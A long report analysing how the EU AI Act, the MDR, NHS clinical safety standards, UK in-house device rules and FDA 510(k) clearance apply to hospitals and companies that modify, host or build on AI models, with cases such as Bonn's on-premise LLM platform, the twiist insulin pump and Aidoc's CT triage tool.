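The same could happen with the lung tool. If seven in ten marks with a score of 0.7 were real nodules before an update but only five in ten are afterward, the hospital's model will overestimate the risk until someone recalibrates it. The vendor may not know the hospital's model exists. Schnurr finds that the AI Act says little about how companies and hospitals should notify each other of changes. So the hospital should ask for advance notice in its contract and block automatic updates until it has tested them.

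### Whether vendors should support a modified tool

Some vendors void support after any change, for practical reasons. A vendor cannot easily reproduce a fault in weights it has never seen. Its next security update might overwrite the hospital's version or fail to work with it, and complaints about the modified copy could distort the vendor's monitoring of the original.

Clinicians can answer that leaving a model unchanged is more dangerous when it performs badly on their patients. The vendor's version has its paperwork intact but misses 36 more patients in the chest clinic than the fine-tuned one. Schnurr warns that a very broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage vendors and hospitals from improving their systems, and suggests excluding routine changes. Authorities could require a periodic check of the combined effect of small changes so that they don't add up unnoticed.

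The clinicians are right that doing nothing can be dangerous, but that justifies testing a better version properly, not retraining without records. The hospital can also try a permitted threshold, report the missed nodules to the vendor or stop using the tool. The vendors' position is reasonable for modified weights, but it goes too far if the contract also ends support when a hospital uses a setting the vendor provides.

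It is usually best for the vendor to retrain the tool on the hospital's scans, under a change plan or its normal change procedure. The vendor then remains the manufacturer and can test the new version with its full design records. But it may see little profit in doing this for one hospital, and a small hospital has little power to insist. If the hospital does the work itself, it should keep the vendor's version available. RAPS mentions tools that let users return to an earlier state or the factory default. If the hospital's version starts to fail, the radiologists can switch back the same day, and the vendor is again the manufacturer of the tool they are using.

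## A hospital running open-weight language models on its own servers

An open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, usually has no stated medical purpose, so the hospital that installs it decides what it is for, sometimes without realizing it. By contrast, a hospital that repurposes a purchased lung tool is changing a purpose the vendor has already written down.

University Hospital Bonn runs open-weight language models on its own servers for more than 10,000 employees. Its compliance department concluded that the hospital is a deployer, not a provider, under the AI Act. That conclusion is doubtful even for general office use, and some of the radiologists' uses also raise a question under the MDR.

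### What Bonn installed and who approved it

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs on one server with eight graphics processors. The server is in the hospital's data centre, so patients' data never go to an outside company. For the pilot, it ran a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Staff use the platform through a chat page in their browser.

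The chat page and the program that runs the model are existing open-source software. The hospital's own work was mainly to isolate them. The model has no route to the internet, firewall rules block outgoing traffic, and a monitor shuts the software down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. These precautions also protect against malicious code hidden in a downloaded model.

Five parts of the hospital had a say:

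- The board of directors approved the funding and the use of clinical infrastructure.
- The data protection officer asked for a written assessment and a limit of 30 days on stored chats.
- The information security officer required a live audit and a document on the security measures.
- The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and nobody collected usage statistics to monitor staff.
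- The compliance department examined the AI Act, chose the deployer role and required a course on AI before anyone could log in.

Nowak and colleagues report no check against the MDR. If the platform turned out to be a medical device, its manufacturer would have to learn from clinical use. Two of the conditions would make that harder, because chats disappear after 30 days and nobody may track how individual employees use the system. The hospital could still collect error reports and anonymous counts for each task.

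### What the pilot found

Twenty-two radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used the system for a week in July 2025. They could choose from ten prompt templates, ready-made instructions shown as buttons on the chat page. Afterwards they rated each template they had used and reported critical errors, mistakes that could harm a patient if nobody corrected them.

The table adds a likely MDR status to the results. The status depends on what each template asks for, and no authority has ruled on any of the templates.

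| Template | Users | Users who reported critical errors | Would it make the software a medical device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an e-mail | 5 | 0 | No |
| Correct grammar | 13 | 0 | No |
| Translate a text | 2 | 0 | Probably not |
| Suggest diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 | Not if staff use the codes only for billing |
| Sort a CT report under headings | 5 | 1 | Probably not, since it keeps the radiologist's wording |
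| Explain a report to the patient | 7 | 0 | Probably not, unless it adds a medical judgement |
| Write a follow-up report | 7 | 0 | Arguable, since the model decides which findings count as unchanged |
| Review a report | 18 | 2 | Arguable, since the model also checks medical correctness |
| Draft a conclusion from findings | 16 | 3 | Probably |
| Apply a clinical guideline | 10 | 0 | Very probably |

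Drafting conclusions had the lowest median quality rating, 6 out of 10. Translation had the highest, 9.5, but only two people had tried it. The guideline templates scored 8.5.

These figures cannot give an error rate because they count users, not outputs. They also include only the errors that radiologists noticed. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that no independent panel checked the output. The pilot also did not test the system at hospital-wide scale, since the server never handled more than two requests at once.

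### Whether Bonn is only a deployer

The AI Act has separate provider roles for models and for systems. The Bonn hospital is not the provider of DeepSeek-R1, because it neither trained nor published the model. But it did put together the chat platform, which is an AI system.

A hospital can be a provider even if only its own staff use the system, because the definition of "putting into service" on the AI Act Service Desk includes supply "for own use". Bonn is probably both provider and deployer, because it combined the model with a chat page, security controls and templates, then offered the result to its staff as an official hospital service. *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Law & More, similarly says that businesses will often be providers if they build a chatbot on someone else's model and offer it under their own name.

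Nowak and colleagues say that they developed the platform, which weakens any argument from the compliance department that the hospital only installed finished components. The department could also argue that the law is unclear about internal systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the Act's application to such systems an open question, although it identifies at least four readings that could bring them within scope.

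For e-mails and grammar, the label makes little practical difference because the system is not high-risk. A chatbot provider's main extra duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and employees who have passed a compulsory course on the system presumably know that already. Authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

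Whether a hospital counts as a provider or a deployer matters more for medical uses because the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says about it. A hospital that considers itself only a deployer may check DeepSeek's statements but not its own.

### How a template creates an intended purpose

A radiologist who types a diagnostic question into an empty chat box is making an individual decision. A prompt template is different because the hospital wrote it, tested it and made it available to everyone. It works much like instructions for use, which help define a device's intended purpose under the MDR.

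One of Bonn's guideline templates instructs the model to assign each lesion on a prostate MRI a PI-RADS category, which rates how likely the lesion is to be significant cancer, and to recommend what to do next. Another instructs it to recommend follow-up for lung nodules that doctors find by chance, using the Fleischner Society's guideline.

The nodule template contains the hospital's own medical rule. If a report mentions no risk factors, the model must treat the patient as low-risk unless the nodule itself looks suspicious. Suppose a heavy smoker has a single 5 mm solid nodule, and the radiologist didn't mention smoking in the report. The template's guideline summary gives high-risk patients the option of another scan after 12 months, but recommends no routine follow-up for low-risk patients. The smoker would get the low-risk advice even if the model followed its instructions perfectly.

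Small mistakes in a template can matter too. The kidney cyst template, as printed in the paper, counts a blunt-edged bulge in the cyst wall as "irregular thickening" if it measures 3 mm or more. The published classification, Bosniak 2019, sets the limit at 3 mm or *less*. The printed rule would therefore exclude a 2 mm bulge, which Bosniak 2019 puts in a class with a cancer risk of about 50%. The mistake may only be in the paper's version, but a manufacturer's checks should catch this sort of fault.

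The template makes the software take one patient's report, choose a row in the guideline table and recommend a scan, so the software informs a decision about that patient's diagnosis or treatment. The best argument against device status is that the guidelines are public and a radiologist could look up the same row. A PDF of a guideline is not a medical device, but it leaves the radiologist to apply the guideline to the patient.

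Extracting information can have a medical purpose even if the model gives no advice. A hospital might run a language model over every CT report to extract nodule sizes, then use them to decide whom to invite for another scan. If the model misses a nodule, the patient may not be invited. The same extraction would not make the software a device if researchers only wanted to count nodules in old reports.

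Staff training material can create a purpose in the same way. If an exercise in the compulsory course had staff paste in a prostate report and ask for a PI-RADS category, the hospital would be teaching a diagnostic use. The course could also narrow the purpose by explaining which questions staff must not ask.

### Whether a disclaimer prevents it

Bonn defined its system as text support "without autonomous clinical decision-making". The MDR covers software that informs a doctor's decision as well as software that acts alone, so neither this definition nor checking by a radiologist excludes the system from the regulation.

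A disclaimer can work if everything else is consistent with it. If a hospital offered an empty chat page, forbade diagnostic questions and provided templates only for office work, a single doctor who broke the rule would be using the system outside its intended purpose. But an authority is unlikely to accept a general disclaimer next to a button for generating a cancer category.

Authorities have not always enforced these rules strictly. Stephen Gilbert, a regulatory scientist at EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden, has called for enforcement in clear cases where unsafe language-model apps are on the market. A hospital should not mistake the past lack of enforcement for approval.

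If Bonn kept the guideline templates, it would very probably be the manufacturer of an in-house device and have to meet the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR. If it did not meet them, it would need a notified body. From August 2028 it would also have the AI Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 25(1) of that Act covers anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk.

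The simplest solution would be to separate the two kinds of template. The general chat service could keep the office templates and change models freely. The guideline templates could run in a separate in-house device with one fixed model, its own risk analysis and a test on local reports. Changing that model would mean repeating the test, since Nowak and colleagues describe their own error rates as a snapshot of a past model. The platform's code is already public, but Bonn would need to consider whether to publish a complete guideline device, since this could raise the problem that led Leipzig to leave a module out of AMPEL.

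### What counts as a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate duties for publishers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two indicative criteria:

- Training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a processor makes.
- The model can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

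The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek-R1 builds on a model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1 also generates text, so it meets both criteria.

A CT segmentation network meets neither criterion. It produces outlines, and training one usually takes far less computation. Bonn's eight processors would need about 15 months at their theoretical top speed to reach 10^23 operations. Even a huge segmentation network would probably fall outside the definition because segmentation is a narrow task, whether the network labels one structure or 117. The Commission's examples exclude a model trained with 10^24 operations that generates text but can only transcribe speech well.

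The guidelines also explain when fine-tuning makes someone the provider of a new general-purpose model. The indicative threshold is one third of the computation used to train the original. For DeepSeek-R1, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or 14 years on Bonn's server at top speed. If the hospital couldn't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold would be a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for the most powerful models.

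A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own reports will almost never use enough computing power to become a model provider. Even a company that did would only have to document its own changes and the data it added. The hospital can still become the manufacturer of a device, because the MDR has no computing threshold.

### What the publisher owes an integrator

*Article 53*, in the current text on the European Commission's AI Act site, gives publishers of general-purpose models four main duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to companies that build on the model, having a policy for complying with copyright law, and publishing a summary of the training content.

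The information for integrators has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the systems it can go into
- the rules on acceptable use, the licence and the release date
- the architecture, number of parameters and formats of input and output
- the software, tools and instructions needed to integrate the model
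- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the publisher selected and cleaned them

This would help a company identify the model and describe its origins. The list does not require accuracy figures for any medical task, so the company would still have to test whether the model can apply PI-RADS to its customers' reports.

Publishers of open-source models do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for integrators, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they must not charge for it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations.

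DeepSeek-R1 falls below that level and has a permissive MIT licence, so it probably qualifies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives publishers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. That deadline applies to the version Bonn used in its July 2025 pilot, so DeepSeek may not publish the model's training summary until then.

The July 2026 amendment left Article 53 unchanged, but the European Commission gained the power to fine publishers on 2 August 2026. Integrators can also complain, as the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A complainant has to show that it is a downstream provider, which would be difficult for a hospital that has classed itself as only a deployer.

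### The conflict with the written-agreement rule

The open-source exemption from Article 25(4)'s written-agreement rule, which applies from August 2028, does not cover general-purpose models.

Suppose a company builds a high-risk device on DeepSeek-R1. Article 53 does not require DeepSeek to prepare information for integrators, but Article 25(4) requires it to agree in writing on the information this company needs. One can reconcile the two by treating Article 53 as the general rule for everyone who downloads the model and Article 25(4) as a stricter rule for high-risk uses. That reading fits the wording, but DeepSeek may not know that the company exists and has little reason to sign an agreement.

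Schnurr's proposal to limit Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract would remove most of the conflict. But the special treatment of general-purpose models would then have little effect, since a company that downloads an open model normally has only a licence. The new complaints channel doesn't help either, because it covers only Articles 53 to 55. A company planning such a device should find out before development whether the model's publisher will sign an agreement, and if it won't, another model may be safer.

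### MedGemma leaves authorisation to the developer

MedGemma is a family of Google models for building healthcare software. They have 4 or 27 billion parameters, and most can interpret medical images as well as text. Google suggests uses such as drafting image reports but says the model "isn't yet clinical-grade".

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) allow clinical use but require developers to seek any authorisation their product needs. They also forbid any use that could lead an authority to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. This clause cannot bind the authority, which would look at Google's own statements about the model's purpose, but Google can end the agreement if a developer breaches the clause.

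Google can end the MedGemma licence, even if the developer has not breached it, if Google reasonably concludes that an authority may regard Google as the device's manufacturer. The developer must then stop using the model and delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions. A hospital could therefore lose a working device for reasons unrelated to its patients. A company that builds on MedGemma should negotiate separate terms or have a tested replacement ready.

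The terms also require the developer to cover Google's costs if the developer's use of the model injures someone, although this cannot reduce what Google might owe the patient.

MedGemma is free, but it is probably not open-source in the AI Act's sense, because the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions that protect public safety or fundamental rights, and MedGemma's clause about manufacturers protects Google. If MedGemma counts as a general-purpose model, which is likely for a text-writing model of this size, Google would have to give integrators the information in Annex XII. The table compares MedGemma with the other two models.

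| Model | General-purpose? | Information for integrators under Article 53 | Written agreement for a high-risk device |
|---|---|---|---|
| TotalSegmentator, main network | No | Not required | Very probably exempt |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Probably exempt | Required from August 2028 |
| MedGemma | Probably | Probably required | Required from August 2028 |

### Prof. Valmed has a CE mark

In February 2025, Gilbert told VDE (2025), a German technology association, that he knew of no approved medical device based on a large language model. Two months later, VDE announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed in class IIb, making it the first AI tool for clinical decision support in that class. VDE had worked with the company on the project, so its announcement is not an independent assessment.

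Prof. Valmed answers medical professionals' questions. Its language model searches a database of validated medical sources and gives references with its answers, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. A doctor can therefore check where a statement came from, although the model can still misread a source or leave out an exception. Both announcements refer only to a "large language model" without naming it. Buyers should ask which model and version the product uses, and whether the maker retests the product before changing either.

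The maker had to do the work that Google leaves to developers, including stating a medical purpose and producing a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation for the notified body. The MDR requires this whether the maker trained the language model or licensed it.

The certificate does not show how often the answers are right or whether patients do better. It also predates the AI Act's high-risk duties. Prof. Valmed can stay on the market after August 2028 without meeting those duties as long as its design does not change significantly, but replacing the language model could well count as a significant change.

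Prof. Valmed also makes it harder for a hospital to justify building a similar device. Bonn would have to show that no CE-marked product met its patients' needs well enough before it relied on Article 5(5) for its guideline templates. It could argue that Prof. Valmed searches medical literature and does not classify the lesions in a radiologist's report. Its case would be weaker for a chatbot that answers general questions about guidelines.

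## NHS trusts that both make and use software

In England, a hospital that builds its own clinical software has to assess its safety under two national standards, once as the maker and once as the user. DCB0129 applies to whoever makes a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses it on patients. Usually a software company has to meet the first, and an NHS trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, has to meet the second. A trust that turns a downloaded network into working software has to meet both.

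The standards cover more than medical devices. Under NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance*, they apply to publicly funded software that influences individual patients' care in real time or near real time, including devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The standards do not cover software for population statistics or software built into a physical device, such as the dosing algorithm in an infusion pump.

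### What the maker and the user each have to write

Both standards require a hazard log, a safety case and a named clinical safety officer. The hazard log lists each way the software could contribute to harming a patient, with its risk rating and the measures against it. The safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The clinical safety officer oversees this work and signs it off before the software goes live. According to the consultation paper for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the officer must be a registered health or care professional, so the engineer who downloaded the network may not qualify.

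The table shows how the two files might differ for the radiotherapy outlining software.

| | As maker (DCB0129) | As user (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hazard | The network draws the spinal cord a centimetre to one side | A busy planner accepts the outline without checking it |
| Possible measure | The software rejects scans of patients lying face down | A second person checks the cord on every plan |
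| Evidence for the safety case | Tests on local scans and a review of the network's known faults | Training records and a trial run in the department |
| Reason to revise the file | New weights or code | A new scanner, a new group of users or a new version |

When a trust buys software, its safety file and the manufacturer's act as checks on each other. DCB0160 requires the trust to ensure that the manufacturer complies with DCB0129, according to NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160*. The trust's safety officer can read the company's safety case and ask why a hazard is missing. A trust that made the software would be reviewing its own work. If its developers overlooked patients lying face down, its planners may too. Having a different safety officer sign each file would restore some of the check.

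The duty applies to manufacturers mainly through procurement. A trust that downloads a free network buys nothing, so it has no contract under which to ask the publisher for a safety case.

### How binding the standards are

The current versions of the standards date from 2018, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official entry for DCB0160, still lists that standard as active. NHS bodies must "have regard to" the standards, meaning they must take them into account and need a good reason to depart from them. This is a weaker duty than NHS Digital's phrase "legally mandated" suggests.

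Parliament has since created stronger powers. A change in force since July 2025 replaced the duty to "have regard to" standards with a duty to comply, and another in force since February 2026 allows that duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers for future revisions, but the 2018 versions keep the weaker duty.

NHS England is revising DCB0129 and DCB0160. Its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the dates of a public consultation as 29 June to 11 September 2026. The questions included whether low-risk products need fewer documents, whether people without professional registration could become safety officers, and whether the accompanying guidance should cover AI. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, every group wanted the standards to stay compulsory and named AI governance among the gaps.

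NHS England also asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. Dropping them for companies' devices would remove some duplication, because device law already requires companies to manage risk. But the device rules that apply to devices made by trusts are mostly guidance.

### The British exemption for devices a hospital makes itself

Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, not the EU's MDR. *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), lists the activities that can make a hospital a manufacturer, including developing device software and giving a medical purpose to a product not approved as a device. A trust that uses a downloaded research model to plan treatment does both.

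The trust can avoid the usual conformity assessment and UKCA mark (the British counterpart of the CE mark) if it uses the device only on its own premises or in the immediate vicinity and does not transfer it to another legal entity. But the 2002 Regulations contain this exemption only for laboratory tests. For software, it exists only in guidance from the regulator, MHRA. MHRA acknowledges this, describes the exemption as long-standing practice and intends to put it into law.

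The Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine (IPEM), the professional body for medical physicists and clinical engineers, says in its best-practice guidance that in-house devices do not have to meet the full requirements because hospitals do not place them on the market. That reason is incomplete, since the regulations also cover devices that a manufacturer puts into service. The MHRA is unlikely to pursue a trust for following the MHRA's own guidance, but that guidance would not bind a court hearing an injured patient's claim.

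MHRA's *Leading practice guidelines* largely match the EU's in-house conditions, including a market search, a suitable quality system, technical documentation and a public declaration. They go further by recommending that a trust report all adverse incidents to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, tell patients that it made the device, and document their consent before use. Getting consent is awkward for software that runs in the background on every scan, though a radiotherapy department could add a paragraph to the form patients already sign.

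The exemption sets strict limits on transfer. In MHRA's *Illustrative examples*, a trust may use its own antibiotic dose calculator, but it may not let staff of another organisation in the same building use its software, or give patients an app for use at home. The limits are looser in one example, where a university laboratory and a hospital in a joint health partnership could count as one legal entity. A British hospital might therefore not need to move university programmers onto its own payroll.

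A trust can also pay someone else to build the device if it keeps enough control, for instance by auditing the contractor and requiring it to report changes. The publisher of a free pre-trained model agrees to neither, so the trust should treat the model as a component of unknown provenance rather than as subcontracted work.

The first two steps in IPEM's guidance are to decide whether the product is a medical device and then to make it under a quality management system. The first step is easy to miss with software. IPEM's *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024) warns that even a small script may be a device, and that hospital programs may contain open-source routines or code from other groups. Thirty lines of code that run a downloaded network and copy its outlines into the planning system could therefore be a device.

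### The team at Guy's and St Thomas'

Clinical Scientific Computing, a group at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust in London, develops medical software in-house. Its quality system has been certified to ISO 13485 since 2022. The certificate covers machine-learning devices that analyse images for diagnosis and others that analyse non-image data, all for use only within the trust. On a strict reading, it would not cover the outlining software, which analyses images to plan treatment. It also does not certify the products themselves, so it cannot show that any of the team's AI tools is accurate.

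In January 2026, the team announced that it had published the quality system as a set of free templates with instructions. Ross (2026), in *CSC Open-Sources Its ISO 13485 QMS*, reports that the system had been through 18 internal and three external audits. The team wrote it for NHS institutions that want to set up similar groups, and hopes start-ups and universities will use it too.

For devices under the exemption, the MHRA only encourages hospitals to consider ISO 13485 certification, so Ross overstates the position in writing that it requires organisations that manufacture devices to comply with the standard. The Leipzig group made the same objection to publications about in-house software, and Steinbach and colleagues cite the London team's website among their examples. A small trust can use the templates without seeking a certificate.

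The team's website describes AI applications that it intends to run on AIDE, a deployment platform, or as stand-alone devices, but names none in routine use. From the roles and standards it lists, an outlining network would probably take this route:

1. A development lead defines the intended purpose, checks the market and assigns the software a safety class under IEC 62304. The classes run from A to C according to the harm a failure could cause.
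2. The developers fix the version of the weights, write requirements for the network and test it on the trust's own scans.
3. The clinical safety officer leads the work on the hazard log and safety case, covering both the software and its use in the department.
4. The trust releases the software, collects faults and corrections, and repeats the relevant tests before any update.

The team keeps its quality system on GitHub and generates some documents automatically, which reduces the work for later releases.

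Besides providing templates, the team advises other trusts on developing medical software, although not as a public service, according to Steinbach and colleagues. It has also announced a set of completed example documents, which could be more useful than blank forms because they would show newcomers how much detail is enough.

The team can share documents and advice, but under the MHRA's rules it cannot give another trust a finished tool without a UKCA mark, because even a free loan counts as placing the device on the market. The MHRA is exploring ways to allow such transfers.

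The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH) has taken a different approach with its digital growth charts, registering with the MHRA as the manufacturer and also publishing code under an open-source licence. RCPCH's *Quality Management System* excludes third parties that deploy the code themselves, who take on the manufacturer's or deployer's responsibilities. The College is therefore the manufacturer for trusts that use its own service, but a trust that runs its own copy of the code may become the manufacturer of that copy.

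### What hospitals do in practice

Hospitals do not have to register in-house devices, so the MHRA has little idea how many there are. Its survey in August and September 2025 received 137 responses. MHRA's *Health Institution Exemption* (2025) reports that about half the respondents said they used the exemption, and that software was the most common type of device they made under it, at 54%. The table shows some of the practices they reported.

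| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | 94% |
| Work under a quality management system | 90% |
| Look for commercial alternatives before making a device | 79% |
| Keep looking afterwards | 36% |
| Report incidents within their organisation | 87% |
| Report incidents through the Yellow Card scheme | 24% |

The paperwork before release looks good, but many hospitals do much less once a device is in use. Outside reporting may be low partly because there was little to report, as 73% of respondents knew of no safety or quality problem. Actual practice is probably worse than the table suggests, because the answers come from volunteers describing their own work, and hospitals that don't realise their scripts are devices are unlikely to have taken part.

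Unclear rules are part of the problem. Only a third of those using the exemption found the MHRA's guidance clear, and many relied on IPEM's instead. The MHRA replaced its guidance that December and added worked examples, so more users may now find it clear.

Nuclear medicine departments have long written their own software. Murray, Scuffham and colleagues surveyed them in *UK national survey on nuclear medicine in-house clinical software* (2025). Steinbach and colleagues cite that survey to support their view that hospitals often develop no software when they apply the standards for commercial products to in-house work.

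Departments in Glasgow had several locally written programs for calculating how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, which doctors use to set some chemotherapy doses. NHSGGC's *Web application for calculating glomerular filtration rate* describes how the local health board replaced them with one program built under ISO 13485, and reports that unregulated local software does these calculations across the UK. The stricter standard did not stop development in this case. The departments first agreed on common procedures, so they could all use one properly documented program.

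Old software is a concern in England too. NHS England's focus groups reported very old systems, and systems in regular use that had never properly followed the clinical safety standards. A trust may need to list the scripts its departments already run before it writes a safety case for a new neural network.

### Northern Ireland and the reforms of 2026

The rules differ within the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland still follows EU device law, and the MHRA directs hospitals there to the EU's guidance.

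| | England | Scotland and Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device law | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | EU MDR |
| Basis of the exemption for in-house software | MHRA guidance | MHRA guidance | Article 5(5) of the MDR |
| Legal duty to consider DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Yes | No | No |

A hospital in Belfast therefore has a firmer legal basis for its own software than one in London, but the conditions it must meet are also legally binding. The Belfast hospital has no legal duty to follow the English clinical safety standards, although the hazard logs they call for would help it meet the MDR's risk management requirements.

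Several reforms are in progress in Great Britain. An independent commission on AI in healthcare published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted them all in October (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Accepting them does not by itself change any legal duty. Earlier that year, the government also consulted on recognising CE-marked devices indefinitely. That would keep more commercial products available in Britain, which could make it harder for a trust to show that it needs to build its own.

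The requirements for new devices will change first. The MHRA (2026) published draft regulations on 8 May, which Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* describes as a broad package of pre-market requirements. MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations* does not list a statutory exemption for hospitals among the regulations' contents. The regulations will bring the essential safety requirements, which the MHRA expects in-house devices to meet, closer to the EU's. A trust that completes its technical documentation now should therefore check it against the new requirements once they are final.

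## A device built on another party's algorithm in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk medical devices, including software, through the 510(k) procedure. A company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The company that holds the clearance is responsible for the device, even if another party wrote its software.

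The twiist insulin pump, for example, uses dosing software derived from Tidepool Loop, an open-source project that has its own FDA clearance. The algorithm applies formulas that people wrote and is not a trained network, so the company that built it into the pump could read and check every line. It could not usefully do that with a file of weights.

### Who holds what for the twiist pump

Tidepool is a non-profit organisation that grew out of patients' efforts to build their own insulin systems, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA cleared its iPhone app, Loop, on 23 January 2023. Tidepool has published its submission documents and data from an observational study of Loop users. Steinbach and colleagues, who consulted the Tidepool community while planning AMPEL, describe Loop as the only open-source medical device software with FDA clearance.

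DEKA Research & Development, an American device company, rewrote Loop in another programming language so it could run on DEKA's own pump. It then obtained a separate clearance for the result, DEKA Loop. A third company, Sequel Med Tech, sells the pump and software as twiist.

| Party | Authorisation or role | Main duties for twiist |
|---|---|---|
| Tidepool | Holds the clearance for the original iPhone app and licenses Loop to others | None under DEKA's clearance |
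| DEKA | Holds the clearances for DEKA Loop and the pump | Keeps the design and change records, runs the quality system, reports faults to the FDA and carries out a safety study |
| Sequel | Sells the system, and is the company named for its disposable cassette in the federal device register, AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* (2025) | Handles sales and customer support |

In a June 2026 clearance letter, the FDA (2026) reminded DEKA that it must register with the agency, list its devices, label them truthfully and report adverse events. DEKA must also review, approve and document every design change, even one that needs no new clearance.

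A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one. Finding the cause can involve several companies, because the pump also depends on a glucose sensor made by someone else. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for DEKA Loop mentions a plan that sets out whether DEKA or the maker of a connected device investigates and reports faults. The FDA accepted the plan but did not publish how it divides these duties. The public documents also do not show whether DEKA and Tidepool must tell each other about faults in the algorithm they share.

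### How DEKA reused Tidepool's evidence

Loop predicts a patient's glucose up to six hours ahead from sensor readings, past insulin doses and what the patient enters about meals and exercise. The software then raises, lowers or suspends the background supply of insulin. It can also recommend an extra dose, which the patient has to confirm.

DEKA relied on Tidepool's clinical study instead of repeating it. It argued that the study also supports DEKA's version because the two versions behave identically, and it tested this equivalence in four stages.

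| Test | What DEKA compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Each part of the code, with every line covered | Logically equivalent |
| 25 fixed sets of inputs | Recommended doses and the calculations leading to them | 99.99% equivalent overall |
| 15 simulated days | Responses to meals, exercise and sensor faults in a simulated body | 99.76–100% equivalent |
| About a million random simulated days | The same random inputs in both versions | Equivalent on 99.76% of the days |

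From the last row, the two versions differed on about 2,400 simulated days. DEKA reviewed each of these days and traced the differences to rounding. The two processors round numbers slightly differently, which rarely matters unless a value is very close to a hard limit. For instance, if the software stops insulin when it predicts glucose below 70 mg/dl, a prediction of 69.9999 stops insulin but one of 70.0001 does not.

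A company that moved a segmentation network to new hardware could test it in much the same way, by running the original and the copy on the same scans. But the test would show only that the copy matches the original. DEKA could rely on such a test because Tidepool had already satisfied the FDA about the original. The publisher of TotalSegmentator disclaims clinical use, so a company that proved its copy identical would still have no clinical evidence from the publisher to rely on.

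DEKA also had to help fill gaps in the evidence on Loop. The FDA was unsure how well Loop would perform in a wider population than Tidepool had studied, and it had planned to order a safety study after Tidepool launched its app. Tidepool had not started selling the app when the FDA cleared DEKA Loop, so that study had not begun. The FDA therefore ordered one from DEKA. The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* dates the order to 1 May 2025, lists the study as ongoing, and shows no active order for Tidepool.

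The first clearance of DEKA's twiist covered people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over, but twiist's *Safety Information* now also includes adults with type 2. Evidence from the original patients cannot establish how the software performs in adults with type 2. By contrast, when DEKA added an Android app in 2026, it submitted bench tests and no clinical data, because the pump hardware and the dosing software had not changed.

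### A cleared imaging tool built on a foundation model

One of the clearest public examples involving a trained network is a triage tool from the Israeli company Aidoc, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 7 January. The tool flags CT scans that may show one of 11 urgent findings, such as appendicitis or a spleen injury, so that a radiologist can look at them sooner. According to the public summary, it is "fine tuned from a locked foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "locked" means that its weights no longer change in use.

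Aidoc (2026) says it developed the foundation model itself, so it is both publisher and integrator and should have all the training records. But the summary says only that the algorithm was trained on labelled images. It does not give the number or origin of the training scans, or describe the data behind the foundation model.

The summary gives much more detail about testing. Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans, using 1,769 different scans in all, from six American sites. Three senior radiologists supplied the reference answers. The test scans came from a different period or a different centre from the training scans, and the development team had no access to them. Sensitivity ranged from 94% for obstructing kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%. The summary also breaks the test scans down by patients' age and sex, scanner manufacturer and slice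 thickness.

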